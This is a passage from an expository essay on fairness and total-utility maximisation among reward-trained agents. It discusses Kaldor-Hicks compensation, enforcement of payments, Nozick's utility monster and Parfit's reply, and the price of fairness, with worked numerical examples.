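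This defence does not help agent 1 if the losses are correct as written. Efficient but Unfair counts agent 1's hundredth unit of loss as no worse than its first, and agent 2's hundredth unit of gain as no less valuable than its first. If both are true, total utility rises without limit, and anyone who objects to the outcome has to object to maximising the total.

### Maximising first and compensating afterwards

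A third defence is that the planner can maximise the total and leave its division to taxes and payments. This argument draws on two related tests that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, under which a change counts as an improvement if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off.

Any increase in u passes this test if the agents can make payments in the same units as their losses. In the earlier example, a payment of 105 from agent 2 covers agent 1's loss and still leaves agent 2 better off. Sacrificing agent 1 and then compensating it is better for both agents than the selfish equilibrium or any of the fair outcomes without payment.

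But the game as written has no payments, and agent 2's action affects only its own loss. Agent 2 could compensate agent 1 only if the game added a separate currency.

Adding a currency is not always enough, because some of each payment may be lost. If only a fraction of the money reaches agent 1, agent 2 can afford full compensation only when that fraction is at least 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. With a larger exchange rate, a smaller fraction is enough. In the version with diminishing benefits, agent 2 gains 3.3 at u = 2 while agent 1 loses 2, so full compensation is possible if at least about 61 per cent of the money reaches agent 1.

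Someone also has to enforce the payment, because once agent 1 has taken the loss, a selfish agent 2 does better by keeping everything. A city that collects tolls already holds the money and can return it. Separately trained agents may have no institution that can do this, so a designer who relies on compensation has to build the payments into the system before training the agents to maximize the total.

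### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave the standard counterexample to maximising total utility. He imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Maximising the total would require everyone else to give up everything for the monster.

Agent 2 is a mild version of this monster. It gains only 10 per cent more than agent 1 loses, but because the gain never diminishes, it justifies an unlimited sacrifice. When agent 2's benefit does diminish, the sacrifice stops at u = 2, even though agent 2 at first gains 3 for each unit agent 1 loses. How quickly the benefit diminishes can therefore matter more than its initial size.

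Derek Parfit replied to Nozick that nobody can imagine a life so much better than ours, so our reactions to the utility monster may not be reliable. The reply has some force for people but less for artificial agents, because a designer can create a utility monster, deliberately or by mistake, by putting a large coefficient in one agent's reward. A utilitarian can still say that this reward is not welfare, but then Harsanyi's argument for maximising total welfare does not support maximising the agents' total reward.

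The monster also explains the highest prices of fairness. Suppose ten agents each start with a utility of 10, and the tenth gains 1,000 for every unit that any of the others gives up. If no utility can fall below zero, the total is highest, at 90,010, when the other nine give up everything. Under proportional fairness, each of the nine gives up about 1, and the total is about 9,080. The price of fairness is therefore 89.9 per cent, just below the 90 per cent limit that Cao and colleagues found for ten agents with unequal maximum utilities. The lost utility would have gone to the tenth agent, so anyone who agrees with Nozick about the monster has little reason to regret the loss.
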